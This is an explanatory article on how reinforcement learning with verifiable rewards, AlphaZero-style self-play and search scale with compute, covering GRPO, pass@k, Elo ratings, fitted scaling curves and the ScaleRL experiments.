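# How Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards, Self-Play and Search Scale with Compute

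## What is being scaled, and how is the result measured?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding it when a program called a verifier accepts the result. For a maths problem, the verifier compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code works. This training comes after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. The model before reinforcement learning is called the base model.

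*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) contrasts reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards with the older practice of training on human preferences, where the reward comes from a second model trained to imitate people's judgements. Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect. A verifier costs little to run, so a developer can in principle give the model more practice by buying more computation. How much improvement this brings depends partly on how one defines computation and improvement.

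### Three uses of compute

Reinforcement learning on language models uses computation ("compute") to generate attempts at tasks, called rollouts, and then to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The improvement stays in the weights.

In self-play, a system generates its own training data by playing against versions of itself. The best-known example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) describes how it works. A neural network suggests moves, and a tree search explores possible continuations before choosing a move. The network plays better with the search than alone. It then trains on the games played this way, and the improved network makes the next round of searches stronger. The rules of the game serve as the verifier because they determine who won.

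Test-time compute is the computation a system uses to produce an answer or choose a move after training has ended. A language model can use more of it by writing out more reasoning or trying a problem many times, and a game program can use more by searching a larger tree. None of this changes the weights, so the computation has to be done again for every question.

### One training step

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the details of its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each maths problem the model writes 16 separate solutions, which differ because it picks every token at random according to its own probabilities. A simple program finds the final answer, which the model must put in a set place such as a box, and compares it with the correct one. Say that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and that 4 of the 16 are right. The group's mean reward is then 0.25 and its standard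 deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.43. Each solution receives a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

A right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. The update then changes the weights to make the four right solutions more probable and the twelve wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. Every token in a solution has the same advantage, so a muddled line in a correct solution is reinforced as strongly as the line that solved the problem.

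In each training step, DeepSeek sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 problems, or 512 in total. The run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, took 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this procedure, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The usual method before it, proximal policy optimization, needs a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computation. The original version sampled 64 solutions per question and scored them with a learned reward model, so GRPO does not depend on verifiable rewards, though the two are now usually used together. GRPO also caps the effect of large changes in a solution's probability within a single update and penalises drift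 from a reference copy of the model.

Because rewards are compared within the group, compute spent on a problem is useful only if its solutions receive different rewards. If only one solution in 16 is right, its advantage rises to 3.87, so training strongly reinforces that rare success. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem, which Wang and colleagues describe as a known weakness. The set of useful problems therefore changes as the model improves, and rollouts on the rest are wasted unless the developer filters those problems out.

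### Units of compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and researchers usually state training compute as a total number of FLOP. Studies of reinforcement learning often report GPU-hours instead. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the chip on which most AI runs. To convert to FLOP, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues multiply the running time by the number of chips, each chip's peak speed and the fraction of that speed the chip achieves. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, puts this fraction at around 30–50% for large training runs. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40%, performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour.

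For reinforcement learning, GPU-hours convert only roughly to FLOP. By the standard estimate, a model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token and about six to train on it, so generating a rollout should take less compute than training on it. Yet *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) used 64 of its 80 GPUs to generate rollouts and 16 to update the model. This is probably because a model generates tokens one at a time, which leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic capacity idle. Keeping the GPUs busier can therefore reduce a run's GPU-hours without changing its FLOP.

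### Pass rates and ratings

The usual score on a set of problems is pass@1, the share that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves in at least one of k attempts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 programming problems. Codex solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts.

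The gap between pass@1 and pass@100 comes from problems that the model rarely solves. On three problems printed in the paper, Codex's chance of success in a single attempt was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, which averages to a pass@1 of 0.36. Given 100 attempts, the same model would almost certainly solve the two easier problems and would have a 39% chance of solving the hardest, which averages to a pass@100 of 0.80.

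Making exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n (they used 200), count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible draws of k attempts would include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 attempts are correct, so pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@10 is about 0.95. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.25)^10 gives a slightly low value for pass@10.

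When k is large, researchers also call pass@k coverage, and they use it to judge which problems a model can solve at all. It overstates how well a model would do when nobody can tell which attempt is correct. A version of Codex with further training solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5% with 100 attempts and unit tests to identify a correct one. When Chen and colleagues submitted only the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, it solved 44.5%.

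Games need another measure, since a win means little without knowing the opponent. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a rating such that the difference d between two ratings fixes the expected result:

probability that the higher-rated player wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player with a 200-point lead is expected to win 76% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead 91% of the time, or odds of ten to one. Only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 1,000 points to every player's rating doesn't change the predictions. The system also assumes that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A will tend to beat C, at a predictable rate. Jones gives rock-paper-scissors as a game where this assumption fails and the ratings are uninformative.

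### Curves and axes

In an invented example, a model scores 20, 35, 50 and 65% after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of training compute. On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, where every tenfold increase takes up the same width, the points lie on a straight line and progress looks steady. On an ordinary axis from 0 to 1,000, the first three points are in the leftmost tenth, and the curve rises steeply before becoming almost flat. The run would have reached about 60.5% at 500 units, so the second half of the compute added about 4.5 percentage points.

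In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord objects to the logarithmic compute axis that OpenAI used to present o1, its first reasoning model. He thinks many readers mistook sharply diminishing returns for healthy progress, because compute, and with it money and energy, has to grow exponentially to keep the gains constant. He adds that brute force, meaning running a model many times and keeping the best answer, produces much the same straight line, so the line alone is not evidence of a clever method. Ord's warning about cost is right, but it does not make the axis a bad choice. Where budgets grow tenfold at regular intervals, equal widths on the chart represent equal periods of time.

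What to expect from the next tenfold increase depends on which curve one believes the points belong to. The simplest is the log-linear trend:

score = a + b × log10(compute)

Each tenfold increase adds the same b points, 15 in the example, indefinitely. A power law, the usual form for pre-training, has a ceiling A:

score = A − D / compute^B

D and B are constants that the researcher fits to the data. Each tenfold increase now closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to A, so each gain is smaller than the last. A sigmoid is S-shaped on a logarithmic axis:

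score = S + (A − S) / (1 + (M / compute)^B)

S is the starting score, A the ceiling, M the compute at which the score has made half of its total gain, and B the steepness. Each tenfold increase in compute adds more than the last well below M and less than the last well above it. Far beyond M, the sigmoid and the power law become the same curve, as Khatri and colleagues show, so the choice between them matters most when the data come from early in a run. Around M, the sigmoid is nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, so someone who sees only that part will mistake it for a log-linear trend.

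Four scores do little to determine the shape of a curve. All the curves below pass within three points of every invented score. Both sigmoids start from zero.

| Curve | At 10,000 units | At 100,000 units | At 1,000,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 80% | 95% | 110% (impossible) |
| Power law, ceiling 100% | 72% | 79% | 84% |
| Sigmoid, ceiling 100% | 79% | 88% | 93% |
| Sigmoid, ceiling 80% | 73% | 77% | 79% |

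Predictions for the next tenfold increase range from 7 to 15 points, and they diverge further after that. The same problem occurs in real runs. Khatri and colleagues fitted two curves to data from the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run. The power law gave a ceiling of 100% and the sigmoid gave 64.5%, while the actual score levelled off near 65%.

The log-linear row breaks down because a percentage cannot exceed 100, so any such score must flatten as it nears that limit, however well the training is going. An advance that multiplies a model's odds of success by nine lifts its score from 50% to 90%, and a second advance of the same size lifts it only to just under 99%. The second gain looks small on a chart, although the error rate has fallen by almost nine tenths. Flattening near 100% is therefore weak evidence about the training method, while flattening at 65% needs another explanation,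 such as a limit in the method, the model or the problems.

Elo has no such upper bound. If a game program gains 200 points with every tenfold increase in compute, it wins 76% of games against its original self after one increase, then 91%, 97% and 99%. The win rate flattens while the rating rises by the same amount each time. This happens because Elo is a logarithmic scale. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that a steady rise in Elo per tenfold increase is equivalent to a power law in playing strength, where strength is defined so that the ratio between two players' strengths gives the odds of winning. A rating can still level off when the program or the game limits further improvement. When Jones trained networks of different sizes to play the board game Hex, the rating in each training run climbed to a plateau. The best programs levelled off close to perfect play,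 beyond which no improvement is possible.

A straight line in Elo and a flattening curve in percentages can therefore represent equally good progress, and a straight line in percentages must eventually bend because scores cannot exceed 100%. The question for any of these systems is how much the next tenfold increase in compute improves the result, and how long such gains continue.

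## How does the strength of game-playing systems grow with compute?

Board games offer the cleanest evidence of how strength grows with compute, because a program can play as many practice games as its developer will pay for, and the rules determine the result of each one. The best-studied method is AlphaZero's self-play loop, which researchers have since rebuilt at small scale for half a dozen games.

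### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. The tree search uses both. It runs many simulations, each of which follows the tree down from the current position to one that the search has not yet examined, gets the network's estimate for it, and passes that estimate back up the path. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the rule for choosing which branch to follow. At each position, the search takes the move with the highest value of

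Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result the search has found so far for the move, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The search tries a move with a high P early, but the bonus shrinks each time it tries the move, so it keeps returning only if the results are good. In Braun's example, the network gives a high probability to a move that wins a pawn. The search finds that the opponent has a dangerous reply, lowers its estimate of the move, and spends more of its visits on a safer one.

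The visit counts then form a new set of move probabilities, better than the network's own because they take the replies into account. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move in training and picked moves for both sides from these improved probabilities. When the game ended, the rules gave the result z: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For each position in the game, training then reduced the loss

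(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where v is the network's predicted result, p its probability for each move, and π the search's probability for that move. (A further small term keeps the weights from growing.) The squared term pulls the prediction towards the actual result, and the sum pulls the network's choice of moves towards the search's choice. After enough training, a single evaluation by the network gives much of what once took a whole search.

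The self-play loop needs many games. For AlphaZero's chess training, DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate 44 million games in nine hours, and only 64 newer chips to train the network on them. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the champion chess program at the time, after four hours of training.

Braun's much smaller program shows how much search can add to a network's playing strength. It trained for two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards, at a rental cost of $43. The finished network played at an Elo of 1,658 without search, 2,456 with 100 simulations per move, 2,925 with 1,000, 3,114 with 10,000 and 3,251 with 100,000. Successive tenfold increases from 100 simulations added 469, 189 and 137 points. The gains may have shrunk partly because Braun ran the deepest searches with more branches in parallel, which can make them less accurate. Another partial cause may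 be the many draws in high-level chess, which Silver and colleagues note compress the Elo scale.

### Hex: a straight line between random and perfect play

Jones measured the effect of training compute using Hex, a game whose difficulty he could adjust by changing the size of the board. Two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. On boards up to 9×9, a program called MoHex plays perfectly, so Jones set perfect play at 0 Elo and measured all other play against it.

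He trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the run length and the network size, from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play each other, with 1,024 games per pair. Training took only about 500 GPU-hours in total.

For every level of compute, Jones then took the highest rating that any run had reached. He calls the resulting curve the compute frontier. It is flat at the level of random play, climbs in a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, and is flat again at perfect play. On the climb, his fit is

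Elo = 510 × log10(compute in FLOP) − 430 × board size − 4,400

A tenfold increase in compute thus adds 510 points, which Jones rounds to 500. Adding one row and column to the board subtracts 430 points, and recovering them takes 10^(430/510), or about 7, times as much compute. The compute needed for perfect play therefore rises sevenfold with each step in board size, and by a factor of more than 100,000 from 3×3 to 9×9.

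The line describes the best network for each compute budget. Individual runs level off below it, so a developer who keeps training the same network will not stay on the line. Braun encountered this in chess, where further training was expected to add tens of Elo points at most. A larger network grown from the finished one caught up with it but did not pass it in the time available.

To test whether experiments that need little compute can predict those that need more, Jones also fitted the equation to the smaller boards alone and compared it with the frontiers on larger boards. The predictions were accurate, and the error shrank exponentially as he added more small boards to the fit. Strength also rose smoothly, without the sudden jumps one might expect if a program had discovered a key idea. Jones warns that this smoothness could be peculiar to Hex, which has very simple rules.

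The slope is less certain than the linearity of the trend. Elo ratings rely on strength being transitive, which may not hold in a pool of similar programs. To check this, Jones had every snapshot play a single top program instead of the whole pool. The data were noisier but had the same shape, and the slope was 600.

### Trading training for search

All these ratings come from programs that searched 64 positions per move. Jones also tested snapshots on the 9×9 board with searches of 1 to 512 positions. Each snapshot's rating rose along a sigmoid as the search grew. Ten times more training compute cut the search needed to reach a given rating by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single position.

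At this rate, a program that needs to search 64 positions per move would need only about four after ten times as much training. The extra training reduces total compute only if the program plays enough moves. A network large enough for perfect play on the 9×9 board uses about 500,000 FLOP per evaluation, so searching 60 fewer positions saves 3 × 10^7 FLOP per move. If training compute rose from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP, these savings would offset the increase after about 300 million moves.

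Jones explains that the two amounts differ so much because a search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play over all positions that might arise. The ratio of 10 to 15 comes from one game on one board size, and the experiment does not imply that it carries over to language models.

### Does strength come from drawing more lottery tickets?

Jones observed that a program with twice its opponent's compute wins roughly two thirds of the time, and compared this with a toy model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws a numbers and the other b, each of the a + b numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability a / (a + b). A player with twice its opponent's compute therefore wins with probability 2/3, and one with ten times as much wins with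 probability 10/11, which corresponds to a 400 Elo advantage. Jones suggests that Hex might work similarly if each program in effect holds a pool of strategies whose size is proportional to its compute, and the program with the better strategy wins.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a related interpretation of the Elo system, in which each player holds a number of lottery tickets equal to its strength and one random draw decides the game. In the toy model, the number of tickets is the amount of compute.

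Jones's own fit is steeper than the toy model. A slope of 510 points means that the number of tickets grows as compute to the power 510/400, or about 1.3. A program with twice the compute then wins 71% of games, and it needs only 1.7 times the compute to win two thirds of them. With the slope of 600 from the check against a single opponent, a program with twice the compute wins 74%. The toy model is a fair approximation for Hex, but it fits the single-opponent check less well, and Jones himself allows that the resemblance may be a coincidence.

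Results from other games are stronger evidence against the toy model, which implies a gain of 400 points per tenfold increase in compute in every game. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found a gain of 220 points. We could make the model fit by letting the number of draws grow as a different power of compute in each game, but it would then only restate the fitted curve, not explain it.

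### Connect Four, Pentago and the size of the network

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero programs on two games. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright board and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five and rotate a quarter of the board at the end of every turn. Pentago players have up to 288 moves to choose from, compared with at most 7 in Connect Four. Despite this difference, strength in both games grew as compute to the power 0.55, or 220 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. This trend held until the programs approached perfect play, which the researchers confirmed with a Connect Four solver and, for Pentago, an opponent that used a database of perfect moves.

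Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex gave a much steeper slope. The games differ, and Jones made his networks both deeper and wider, while Neumann and Gros changed only the width. They also left most training settings at their software's default values. Better settings could change the exponents, and they are more confident that a power law exists than they are about its slope.

The same experiments yield a rule for choosing the size of a network. When compute was plentiful, strength grew as the number of parameters N to the power 0.88. When compute was limited and the network had the best size for the budget, strength grew as compute C to the power 0.55. Both can hold only if the best size grows as

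N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) ≈ C^0.62

With ten times the compute, the network should be about four times larger, and the rest of the budget should go into more games. The sizes of the best programs at each budget followed this rule closely. The rule also implies that a developer with a fixed budget should stop training well before the network stops improving, because a larger network trained with the same budget would be stronger.

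When Neumann and Gros extended the line to DeepMind's compute budgets, AlphaZero and its predecessor AlphaGo Zero fell far below it. If the rule applies to chess, shogi and Go, networks up to 100 times larger would have played better after the same amount of training compute. They point to the long, nearly flat ends of DeepMind's training curves, which would be expected if the networks were too small for their budgets.

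This makes it plausible that DeepMind's networks were undersized, but the factor of 100 is a weak estimate. It extrapolates from simple networks at most 256 neurons wide to a different type of network, and from small games to far larger ones. In a third game, Oware, the best network size grows only as C^0.49, which would make the shortfall much smaller. Small networks also have an advantage when time per move is limited, because they leave more compute for search. Neumann and Gros tested this by giving Connect Four programs the same compute per move. Larger networks did better up to a point, but then the trend broke down because the compute limit allowed them so few simulations.

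### Common positions and Zipf's law

These experiments don't explain why strength follows a power law. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, a later study by the same two researchers, looks for an explanation in how often each position occurs. Zipf's law, best known from word counts, holds that the frequency of the nth most common item is proportional to 1/n^α, with α close to 1. Positions in Connect Four and Pentago games between AlphaZero programs followed this law, with α between 0.8 and 1.0.

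The branching of the game tree explains most of this. Suppose every position has seven equally likely moves, and different sequences of moves never lead to the same position. The opening position occurs in every game, 7 positions each occur in one game out of 7, 49 each occur in one out of 49, and so on. A position's frequency is then roughly one divided by its rank. The rules of real games smooth these steps into a line. The study found the same pattern when the moves were random.

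Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that language models learn separate skills in order of frequency. If each skill takes up a fixed share of a network's capacity and the frequencies follow Zipf's law, the error falls as a power law in network size. AlphaZero behaves somewhat like this. Its predictions got steadily less accurate as positions became rarer. Difficulty can't explain that order, because a conventional solver took longest on the most frequent positions, which come early in the game, when the most possibilities lie ahead.

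To test whether the frequencies cause the scaling, Neumann and Gros changed how randomly the trained programs chose their moves. Less randomness makes the programs repeat their most likely games more often, which changes how often each position occurs. The relation between network size and strength changed too, even over a range of settings where the quality of the moves stayed the same. This is good evidence of a causal link, but the theory developed for language models does not fully apply to games. It gives the error an exponent of α − 1, and with α between 0.8 and 1.0, that would mean no improvement with size. Neumann and Gros also assume that positions can stand in for skills, which may not be true, and they have no formula for deriving Elo from prediction error.

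Oware, a game of capturing seeds from pits, and Checkers are exceptions to this pattern. In both, strength rose with network size and then fell as the networks grew further. Oware programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings, so perfect play was not the limit. Both games remove pieces until one side has none left, so the number of possible positions grows and then shrinks over the course of a game, and a few nearly empty boards occur very often. The largest Oware networks predicted these late positions better than smaller networks did, but predicted opening positions worse. During training, the largest network improved on early positions and then lost some of that improvement. Openings matter far more for winning, because search can work out an endgame with few moves left even with a poor network.

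Neumann and Gros suggest that late positions are hard to forget probably because their outcomes are nearly settled, while the correct estimate for an opening keeps changing as play improves. The evidence is weaker for Checkers than for Oware. In their earlier study, they suspected that the cause was how the program encoded the Oware board.

A frontier can hide such failures, as it did for Oware in the 2022 experiments. Oware's frontier was a straight line over several orders of magnitude of compute, rising by about 150 Elo per tenfold increase. The large networks that had trained badly did not appear on it because they never had the highest rating for their compute budget.

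### Games without an opponent

Most reinforcement learning involves a task and a score instead of an opponent. Performance is usually measured by the mean return, the average total reward per attempt. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, use the video game Starpilot to explain why this is a poor measure. In Starpilot, a ship earns 1 point for every enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. A program must learn to aim and dodge before it can score 5 or 10, but it needs little further skill to score 15 or 20. The game's design therefore makes the score rise unevenly with compute.

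Hilton and colleagues replaced the score with intrinsic performance, the least compute that any network in the same family needs to reach that score. If averaging 15 points takes at least 10^15 FLOP, then every program that averages 15 points has an intrinsic performance of 10^15. This removes the unevenness and lets researchers study how to divide a compute budget between network size and practice. In Starpilot, two other simple video games and a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, intrinsic performance followed a power law in both network size and amount of practice. However, the best intrinsic performance at each compute budget equals that budget by definition, so the measure cannot predict how well a larger run will play.

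Some environments have a more informative measure. In CoinRun, a game of running and jumping, each attempt either reaches the coin or fails, and the ratio of failures to successes fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.40 on the easy setting and −0.48 on the hard one. On the easy setting, each tenfold increase in compute divides the ratio by 2.5, so two such increases would raise a 90% success rate to 96% and then 98%. The odds of success thus grow as a power of compute, as the odds of winning do in board games. In Dota 2, a rating similar to Elo fitted well until the highest levels, where progress slowed. Hilton and colleagues suspect that their family of networks has a maximum strength.

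They also used handwritten digits to test how delayed rewards affect the amount of training needed. They varied how many earlier actions the training method credited for each reward, and the training needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly linearly with this number. A longer delay would then increase the training needed for any given level of performance without changing the exponent. The digits came in random order and past actions had no effect on later ones, so the test leaves out much of what makes long tasks hard.

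In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used Elo ratings for games without an opponent. They set aside 1,024 levels of a game and had every trained program attempt each one. For each pair of programs, the one with the higher score on a level won that level, and the researchers calculated the ratings from the win rates. They applied this method to Starpilot and to Craftax, a game of exploration and combat over several floors.

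The researchers first used small runs to work out how the training settings should change with the compute budget, so that larger runs would not use settings that suit only small ones. They then fitted a line to Elo against the logarithm of compute for runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP. The slope was 241 Elo per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. Similar lines for mean return predicted larger runs much less accurately, and in Craftax did not fit even the small runs.

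| Setting | Elo per tenfold increase in compute | Win rate with twice the compute | Win rate with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 510 | 71% | 95% |
| Toy model | 400 | 67% | 91% |
| Starpilot | 241 | 60% | 80% |
| Craftax | 224 | 60% | 78% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 59% | 78% |
| Oware | 150 | 56% | 70% |

Zheng and colleagues tested their fitted curve on larger runs, which most studies of reinforcement learning do not do. At 10^18 FLOP, ten times beyond the fitted data, the prediction was 41 rating points too high in Starpilot and 45 too low in Craftax. At 10^19 FLOP, it was about 80 points too high in both, which corresponds to an error of about 11 percentage points in the win rate. The Craftax run still scored 54.0% on the benchmark, compared with the previous record of 20.6%, but it used more than 30 times as much practice.

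An error of 80 points is small for a hundredfold extrapolation, but Craftax gained less than expected over the last tenfold increase in compute. Between 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, with network sizes set by the fitted rule, the Starpilot rating rose by 210 points, close to the expected 241, while the Craftax rating rose by only 123, about half of the expected 224. Results from one run size are not enough to determine whether the curve is bending or the settings were poorly chosen, but the shortfall is a reason not to extend the Craftax line much further.

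Craftax also has a range of compute where progress is irregular. At 10^14 FLOP a larger network beat a smaller one, at 3 × 10^14 the smaller one did better, and at 10^15 the larger one was ahead again. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the design of the game. Programs first learn to fight enemies, which is easy and earns rewards. Later they learn to enter the dungeon, which earns more, and they stop fighting because the first floor does not require it. A program that replaces one skill with another doesn't need a larger network, so the smaller one does better because it gets more practice for the same compute. The rates at which programs completed each task during training are consistent with this explanation. Researchers use the term ray interference for the underlying problem, in which one source of reward suppresses learning from another.

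The team argues from this that we should not expect a scaling law in every environment, because the way rewards and tasks are arranged can disrupt it. Their data justify caution about scaling laws more than they refute them. Scaling was irregular over about one order of magnitude of compute, and a straight line fit the next two well. However, fitting a curve to the irregular range alone would have led to the wrong conclusion about how large a network to use. All the runs used a single learning algorithm, and another might not have this problem. The rating also only ranks programs against each other, so we can't tell from a gain of 200 points how much more of Craftax a program can complete.

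### What the regularity may depend on

AlphaZero uses the exact rules of the game to compute every position in its search. If the search had to guess the consequences of a move, it would produce less reliable training targets, and its errors could grow with depth. Exact rules matter for learning from search, but Elo can rise steadily without them. The programs in Starpilot and Craftax did not search, and their ratings still rose in a nearly straight line.

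Reliable results may matter more. In all of these experiments, software computes the outcome or score without error, and none of them measured how the slope changes when the check is sometimes wrong. An accident with an earlier version of Braun's chess program gives some idea. That version left positions near the end of long games out of training, so that noisy examples from very long endings would not dominate the data, and it searched those positions less deeply. It became bad at converting an advantage into a win, so more games reached the maximum length without a result, and the program scored these with a shallow search's estimate instead of the true outcome. At the worst point, 27–32% of games ended this way and more than a third of the new training examples carried such an estimate. The bad estimates weakened the network further, which led to still more unfinished games. More compute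 would not have fixed this; Braun had to change how the program ended and scored its games.

Self-play also gives a program an opponent of equal strength at every stage, so either side could win. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this as a natural curriculum, in which the examples progress from easy to hard. A program that played only much stronger or much weaker opponents would learn little, because every game would have the same result.

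Starpilot and Craftax have no such opponent, so having one cannot be a requirement either. Their scores have many gradations and their levels vary from one attempt to the next, so a slightly better attempt usually earns a slightly higher reward. These environments may resemble self-play in that practice keeps producing differences in outcome from which a program can learn. A fixed set of maths problems loses this property as a language model improves, so the developer has to find harder problems or get the model to generate them.

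## What curve does reinforcement learning on language models follow in controlled studies?

When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems, its score must eventually level off, because it cannot exceed 100% and the model runs out of problems it can still learn from. Some of the most detailed measurements of where scores level off come from an October 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods and fit curves to the results. They named the resulting method ScaleRL.

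### The ScaleRL experiments

Most of the runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on worked examples of reasoning. The problems came from Polaris-53K, a set of about 53,000 maths problems. At each step of a standard run, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 48 problems, or 768 in total, and each solution could be up to about 14,000 tokens long. Khatri and colleagues kept 1,000 problems out of training. Every 100 steps, the model attempted each of these 16 times, and its average pass rate gave one point on the curve.

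Through these points they fitted a sigmoid, which in their notation is

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours. A and B are the ceiling and the steepness, as before, while R0 and Cmid stand for the starting score S and the midpoint M. The equation is easier to read in terms of f, the share of the total gain that the model has made so far:

f / (1 − f) = (C / Cmid)^B

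Each doubling of compute multiplies the ratio of gain made to gain remaining by 2^B. If R0 is 0 and A is 100%, f is the pass rate, and the odds of success grow as a power of compute, as they did in CoinRun.

Take an invented run with R0 = 0.30, A = 0.61, B = 2 and Cmid = 5,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Points gained in the last doubling | GPU-hours per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
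| 1,250 | 31.8% | | |
| 2,500 | 36.2% | 4.4 | 290 |
| 5,000 | 45.5% | 9.3 | 270 |
| 10,000 | 54.8% | 9.3 | 540 |
| 20,000 | 59.2% | 4.4 | 2,300 |
| 40,000 | 60.5% | 1.3 | 15,000 |
| 80,000 | 60.9% | 0.4 | 110,000 |

The doublings of compute just before and just after the midpoint add the same number of points, though the second uses twice as much compute. From 20,000 GPU-hours on, each doubling leaves about a quarter of the remaining gap to the ceiling, so the compute needed for each further point rises steeply. At 80,000 GPU-hours, a change in method that halved the midpoint, Cmid, would add only 0.1 points, while one that raised the ceiling, A, to 0.65 would add 4. At 2,500 GPU-hours, halving Cmid would add 9 points and raising A less than 1. This is why Khatri and colleagues chose methods with a high ceiling first and considered speed second.

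### How well the curve predicted longer runs

The main test was the 100,000 GPU-hour run on the 8-billion-parameter model. The sigmoid fitted to the first half of the run had a ceiling of 0.645, and the scores from the second half followed that curve closely. The researchers left out the first 1,500 hours, which in most runs is about one pass through the problems, because the score often rises quickly there before it settles into a regular curve. In this run, the sigmoid's ceiling depended little on which hours were included. It was the same when the fit started at 5,000 hours, and 0.655 when the fit used all 100,000 hours. The power law's ceiling fell from 100% to 74% when the fit started at 5,000 hours.

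The comparison gives the sigmoid a slight advantage, because the fitting procedure only considered ceilings between 45% and 80% and so could not have repeated the power law's worst error. But the estimated ceiling of 64.5% lies well inside that range, and it stayed there whichever subset of the data the researchers fitted. They also ran the standard recipe three times to measure how much the ceiling varies by chance. The fitted ceilings varied by at most ±0.015, so they adopted a margin of error of ±0.02.

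Predicting the score at 100,000 GPU-hours from the first half of the run was relatively easy because most of the gain had already come. On the fitted values (B = 1.70, Cmid = 10,909), the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. In a second long run, on a larger model, the fit used the first 16,000 hours, by which time about 90% of the gain had come, and predicted the score up to 45,000. These tests confirm that a run that has started to flatten will keep flattening as the sigmoid describes, which is useful because several of the other training methods broke down when they ran for longer. They don't show that a fit to the steep part of the curve can predict the ceiling.

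### Which choices moved the ceiling

The clearest changes came from making the whole operation bigger.

| Run | Ceiling A | Steepness B | Midpoint Cmid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ScaleRL | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 2,048 solutions per step instead of 768 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| About 32,000 tokens per solution instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger model | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

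The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token. It passed the smaller model's best score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Larger batches and longer solutions also raised the ceiling, but they more than quadrupled the midpoint. Based on the fitted values, the run with longer solutions overtakes the standard one only after 20,000 GPU-hours or more, so a developer who compared the two in a short experiment would pick the one with the lower ceiling.

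Two technical choices had large effects in shorter runs. One was the loss, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model's parameters. GRPO and its variant DAPO stop learning from a token once its probability has moved too far from its value when the model wrote the solution. A newer loss, CISPO, limits the weight of such tokens but keeps learning from them, and its ceiling was much higher than DAPO's. The other was numerical precision. The GPUs that write solutions and the GPUs that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. This affects the loss, which depends on the ratio between those probabilities. Calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

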